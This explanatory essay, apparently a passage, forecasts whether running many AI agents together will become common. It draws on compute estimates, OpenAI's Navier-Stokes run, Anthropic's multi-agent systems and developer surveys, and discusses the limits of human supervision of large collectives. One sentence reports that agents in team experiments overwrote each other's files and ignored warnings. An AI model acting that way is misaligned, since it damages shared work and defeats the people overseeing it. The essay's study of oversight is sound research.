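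Labels from one arrangement can't safely be reused for another. A model that passed 50 checks alone needs new checks when it joins a team, and so does a team that gets a new task or more members. Results also vary between runs, so it is important to check several. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, someone who inspects five runs has a 59% chance of seeing none of the failures.

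## Will running many models together become common?

"Running many models together" can mean three things. A company can run many copies of one model on a single task, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 agents in September 2026. Someone can combine different models on a single task, as in the example of the five models and the expert. Or many people can each have their own agent, with nobody combining the results. The costs and the evidence differ, so one could become routine while another stays rare.

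### Computing power for half a million copies

Training a language model takes far more computation than using it to write an answer. Anyone who has enough computing power to train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it. Lukas Finnveden estimated how many in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023).

Suppose a model has $p$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes $kp$ operations, where $k$ is a constant. Training on a token takes about three times as many, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much as processing the token. Finnveden assumes that developers follow the "Chinchilla" rule from a 2022 study, which calls for about $m=20$ tokens of training data per parameter. The whole training run then takes $3kmp^2$ operations. If it lasts $N$ seconds, the same hardware can afterwards produce

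$$\frac{3kmp^2/N}{kp} = \frac{3mp}{N}$$

tokens per second. A larger model therefore leaves its developer able to run more copies, not fewer. Each copy costs more to run, but the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size, so the developer also needs much more hardware.

For a concrete figure, Finnveden took the world's AI chips in 2023 to be capable of $4\times10^{21}$ operations per second, and imagined a training run that used a quarter of them for a year, or $3\times10^7$ seconds. With $k=4$, which allows for chips running at half their maximum speed, the largest model they could train has

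$$p = \sqrt{\frac{10^{21}\times 3\times10^7}{3\times4\times20}} \approx 1.1\times10^{13}$$

parameters. The same chips could then produce $10^{21}/(4\times1.1\times10^{13})$, or about 23 million, tokens per second. (The essay's final step shows $1.6\times10^{13}$ parameters instead, which would give only 16 million. This looks like a slip, since the stated assumptions lead to 23 million.) At 50 tokens per second each, that is enough for about 450,000 copies, which Finnveden rounds to 500,000.

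The result is not very sensitive to the inputs. If $C$ is the number of operations per second, the two steps combine into $\sqrt{3mC/(kN)}$, so four times as many chips would only double the output. Training on ten times as much data per parameter would roughly triple it, because the same budget would then produce a smaller model that needs less compute to run. Finnveden acknowledges that many of the world's chips have too little memory to run such a large model, and that the assumed share of a quarter is probably too high.

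The calculation shows that half a million copies could exist, but not that anyone would use them all on one problem. Each could serve a different customer instead. The number of copies would also have to make up for each one's limited ability, which Finnveden lists as an assumption.

### Could people still supervise so many copies?

Twenty-three million tokens per second is far more than the number of people doing AI research. If one token were worth as much as one second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing nearly all the research. Finnveden therefore expected AI's contribution to overtake people's while a token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thinking. The copies would compensate by reasoning at length, splitting tasks into parts, and producing many solutions and choosing among them.

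Finnveden infers that people could give such a collective enough feedback, even if each judgement took a long investigation. The individual models would already have most of the skills, so the collective would need human judgements only for fine-tuning, to point it in a useful direction. If models less capable than people produce a good suggestion, there should usually be an explanation that people can follow. People could then judge a proposal by thinking it through, with help from AI, instead of trying it out.

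The weak-to-strong experiments partly support the idea that labels mainly have to direct skills a model already has. But Finnveden doesn't estimate how many judgements the fine-tuning would take, and points out two weaknesses in the plan. A team that takes it seriously might have to judge changes to software without running them, which would put the team at a disadvantage against competitors. And people may not be able to follow the reasoning on subjects where AI is already much better than they are.

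A reader who reviewed the essay after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 wrote that the essay had missed how much a single model can improve by thinking for longer. Models had also become faster since 2023. Leading ones commonly produced 100 tokens per second, and specialised hardware could run a large open model at about 1,000. At those speeds, the same 23 million tokens per second would amount to 230,000 or 23,000 copies. So the computing power that Finnveden described could go into fewer, longer trains of thought. The reviewer added that developers often ran several long attempts and kept the best, which is still fairly close to Finnveden's original picture.

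Finnveden replied that a long train of thought can also consist of a lot of mediocre thinking that adds up to something better. How developers train such models matters more for supervision. If they reward only the final result, the steps in between may stop making sense to people. Finnveden thought that OpenAI's next model, o3, might already have had enough of this training to undermine the hope that each step would be easy to supervise. There still seemed to be hope that people could judge a readable summary of the argument. A long chain is also harder to spot-check than many short ones, because a person who starts in the middle needs to know what came before.

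### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest run that a company has described was an attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that solved it, and they found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. Their combined output averaged about 410,000 tokens per second, less than 2% of the output in Finnveden's estimate. That is about 41 tokens per second for each agent if all 10,000 ran throughout.

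Researchers helped organise the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem, encouraging them to try different approaches, and moving agents over from other problems when this one looked promising. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that one researcher compared this to a bumblebee pollinating flowers.

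Nobody could have supervised the run by reading it, since one person reading 300 words per minute would need well over 2,000 years of full-time work to get through 130 billion tokens. People didn't need to read it, because another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours and the proof checker confirmed every step. TechSpot notes that few subjects outside mathematics and programming offer such a clear pass-or-fail test.

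Anthropic's search for unknown enzymes had no such checker. Its scientists gave only high-level direction, according to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The run, often described as 950 agents, consisted of 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, not necessarily all running at once, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 clusters of related enzymes in a protein database, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent people 19 reports.

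This approach saved human judgement for the end, so experts had to read 19 reports instead of examining 200,000 clusters. One report described an enzyme system next to a long run of repeated DNA, although the company doesn't yet know what the system does. The finding came from a side investigation in which an agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, so a narrower search might have missed it. But the 19 reports can't show how many equally interesting systems the agents overlooked or rejected. To find out, experts would have to check a sample of the discarded candidates.

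Neither run shows that so many agents were necessary. OpenAI doesn't report trying a smaller group on the same version of the problem with the same model, and nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one agent each. The company also updated its agents to a better version of the model during the Navier–Stokes run, which makes it harder to tell how much the number of agents mattered and how much the better model did.

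### When extra runs pay for themselves

OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried, about 300 billion, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent per hour. At the same hourly rate, the Euler result would have cost about $37,000. These figures are rough because the internal model's real cost is unknown, but they suggest that an ordinary company could afford a run of 100 agents and that a run of 10,000 would need an exceptional reason.

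The same question arises on a smaller scale in everyday products. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent divides a question among several others. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

Suppose one agent costs $1 per task and a team costs $3.75. If the team raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, it is worth the extra $2.75 when a correct result is worth more than $2.75/0.1 = $27.50. If a better model raises the single agent's success rate to 95% and the team's to 97%, that threshold rises to $2.75/0.02 = $137.50. So as models improve, a team can remain more accurate than a single agent yet be worth running on fewer tasks. Cheaper tokens lower the threshold, and an 80% fall in all prices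 would bring it back to $27.50.

In Anthropic's own test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with several Claude Sonnet 4 agents under it, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's research questions. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which divides easily into separate searches. But much of the benefit probably came from using more tokens. In a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so a better model can replace some of the extra runs.

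Using a team of agents can make work faster or slower. Anthropic says that running searches in parallel, instead of one after another, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But the lead agent has to wait for the slowest agent in each batch. If each of five agents takes more than a minute on 10% of tasks, and their delays are independent, the group will take more than a minute on 41% of tasks. Early versions of Anthropic's system also started 50 agents for simple questions. The company now tells the lead agent to use one agent for simple facts, two to four for comparisons, and more than ten only for complex research.

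### Will combinations always beat single models?

Andrew Trask, who works on privacy-preserving AI, makes the boldest case for combining different models. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, he argues that no single model will ever again be the most capable system available. Different models make different mistakes, so a weighted combination cancels some out. If a company releases a better model, others can add it to the combination, which then becomes better still. Trask compares this to the internet, which became more powerful whenever someone connected a stronger mainframe computer to it.

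As evidence, Trask cites OpenRouter's Fusion results and a personal experiment in which a combination of models scored in the low 50s (percent) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to Trask, this was higher than any of the models scored alone.

The argument has a sound mathematical basis, since adding a model never hurts a combination with ideal weights. But it can hurt when the weights are estimated, as Ai and colleagues' results showed, and because models share errors, their mistakes cancel much less than Trask suggests. When one model is far better than the rest, the best combination may just repeat its answers, in which case running the other models adds cost without improving accuracy.

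Trask's arguments about accuracy and cost also support different systems. Errors cancel only when several models answer the same question, which multiplies the cost. The argument about cost is that a good index can send each question to a small model that is good at the subject. This is called *routing*, and it saves money because only one model answers. A router can outperform every model in its pool if different models are best at different subjects, but identifying the best model for each subject requires labels or a good substitute for them.

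Trask concedes that a combination of models takes longer than a single model to start answering, but says it then writes just as fast. The delay may be acceptable for one long answer, but an agent that consults a combination at each of 50 steps would have to wait 50 times.

Access to the best models is a further problem. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an unreleased model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and outsiders can't combine models they can't use. OpenAI, however, can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for. Running many models together can therefore strengthen the largest developers as easily as weaken them. One of Trask's readers added that companies could prohibit customers from blending their models with others, and doubted that open models could keep up if companies stopped others from training on their models' outputs.

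### The argument from diversity

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a narrower claim than Trask. Based on research about human groups, they expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think differently. A diverse group explores more possible solutions and is less likely to settle too early on a promising but wrong one. For example, most researchers blamed stomach acid for peptic ulcers for decades, while a few dissenters continued to suspect bacteria, which proved to be the cause. In a group, some members can also take risks while others check the evidence carefully, which is hard for one researcher to do at once.

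They also cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), under which a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. One condition is that whenever one solver is stuck on a solution that isn't the best, another can improve on it. Current models often don't meet this condition, as in Chen's test, which included maths problems that no model solved.

Singer and Garzino Demo accept that not every way of combining models, or parts of models, is enough. Many large models already contain parts called "experts", but developers train these together towards one goal, so they share blind spots. A model that criticises its own work is also limited by what it knows. Randomness and different instructions can make copies of one model behave differently, but Singer and Garzino Demo expect errors to differ most between models with different training data or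 architectures. They are less clear about how much instructions alone can achieve. They say that asking one model to play devil's advocate isn't enough, but also that giving copies different roles, such as economist and political theorist, can bring the benefits of diversity.

The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence both for and against their view. OpenAI kept the groups of agents partly separate, encouraged different approaches and shared the best ideas later, much as they recommend. But the agents all ran on one model, apart from the update during the run, so the breakthrough did not require different models. A group of different models might still have done it faster or with fewer agents.

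They also underestimate the drawbacks of groups, arguing that AI agents avoid the friction of human teams and that the remaining computing costs are often negligible. Agents don't take offence, but in the experiments on teams they overwrote each other's files, ignored warnings and made the same choices as their neighbours.

### What people use now

Companies that sell multi-agent systems expect them to be widely used. In January 2026 Anthropic predicted that directing AI agents would become the main human role in building software that year. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, is previewing a product that combines several coding agents in one workflow. OpenRouter's Fusion can query a panel of models for every question, but Thomas explains that developers can also let a model decide when the panel is worth the extra cost. This suggests that a single model may answer most questions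 and call on others for a few.

Surveys are better evidence of what people actually do. For Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Most used one agent at a time:

| How people set up their agents | Share of respondents | Of these, use agents daily |
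|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 69% | 54% |
| Several specialised agents | 17% | 85% |
| Several overlapping or coordinated agents | 16% | 77% |

If these shares refer only to people who use agents, about one in ten of all respondents coordinated several. Daily use was more common among people with several agents, which could mean that people add agents as they gain experience, or just that enthusiasts use agents more often and run more of them. Cost seems to have become less of an obstacle. The share of users who called it a barrier fell from 53% in 2025 to 38% in 2026.

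Many respondents also have access to different models. In the previous six months, 61% had used GitHub Copilot and 51% had used Claude Code, so at least 12% had used both. But switching between tools doesn't combine their answers, and the survey had no question about whether people compared two tools' work on the same task.

The survey probably misses some multi-agent use, because people may not know it is happening. Someone who asks Anthropic's research product a question sees one answer, even if ten agents worked on it. Finnveden predicted in 2023 that such a collective might look like a single very capable AI to its users. The survey also mainly covers people in technology, and it is seven months old in a field that changes quickly.

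Human supervision may limit the number of agents more than cost does. Stack Overflow found that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run without supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about agents already in use. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate them. A person who already checks one agent every ten steps can't easily check ten agents. Such a team will benefit from more agents only if it has an aggregator or verifier it trusts.

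### A separate forecast for each

**Running many copies of one model on one task** will probably become routine for valuable problems that divide into parts or have an easy way to check the answer, such as proofs, software flaws and searches of large databases. AI companies already work this way, and products increasingly do it without showing the user. Runs of thousands of agents will probably remain rare outside the companies that own the hardware. The best reason to change this forecast would be tests that compare one agent with many, using the same total number of tokens. If one agent with a long time to think regularly matched 100 agents, there would be little reason to run the 100 except to get the answer sooner. If large groups kept doing better on work that can't be checked automatically, their use could spread much further.

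**Combining different models on one task** will probably remain a minority practice, used for expensive decisions, research reports and second opinions. Routing each question to one suitable model looks more likely to become common, because it can cut costs instead of multiplying them. Trask's "always" is too strong, although combinations will often win on tests where cost doesn't matter. Wide use would be more likely if a mixed panel beat the best single model at the same cost in independent tests, on new tasks graded by people, or if models' errors overlapped much less. It would be less likely if contracts prohibited blending or if one developer's model stayed far ahead of the others for a long time.

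**Many agents serving different people** is the most likely of the three to become common, and is already happening among software developers. It needs no aggregator, and each user can decide whether an agent is worth its price. Finnveden's calculation also applies most directly here, since separate users can keep half a million copies busy without anyone dividing up a problem. Serious security failures or a sharp rise in prices could slow it down. It is much less clear how often these agents will deal with each other or compete for the same resources, because surveys measure how many people use agents, not how often agents encounter each other. Records from shared calendars, code repositories and marketplaces would help show this. They would also show whether the problems in *Worse Together* are common outside experiments, where each person may check their own agent but nobody checks the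 joint result.
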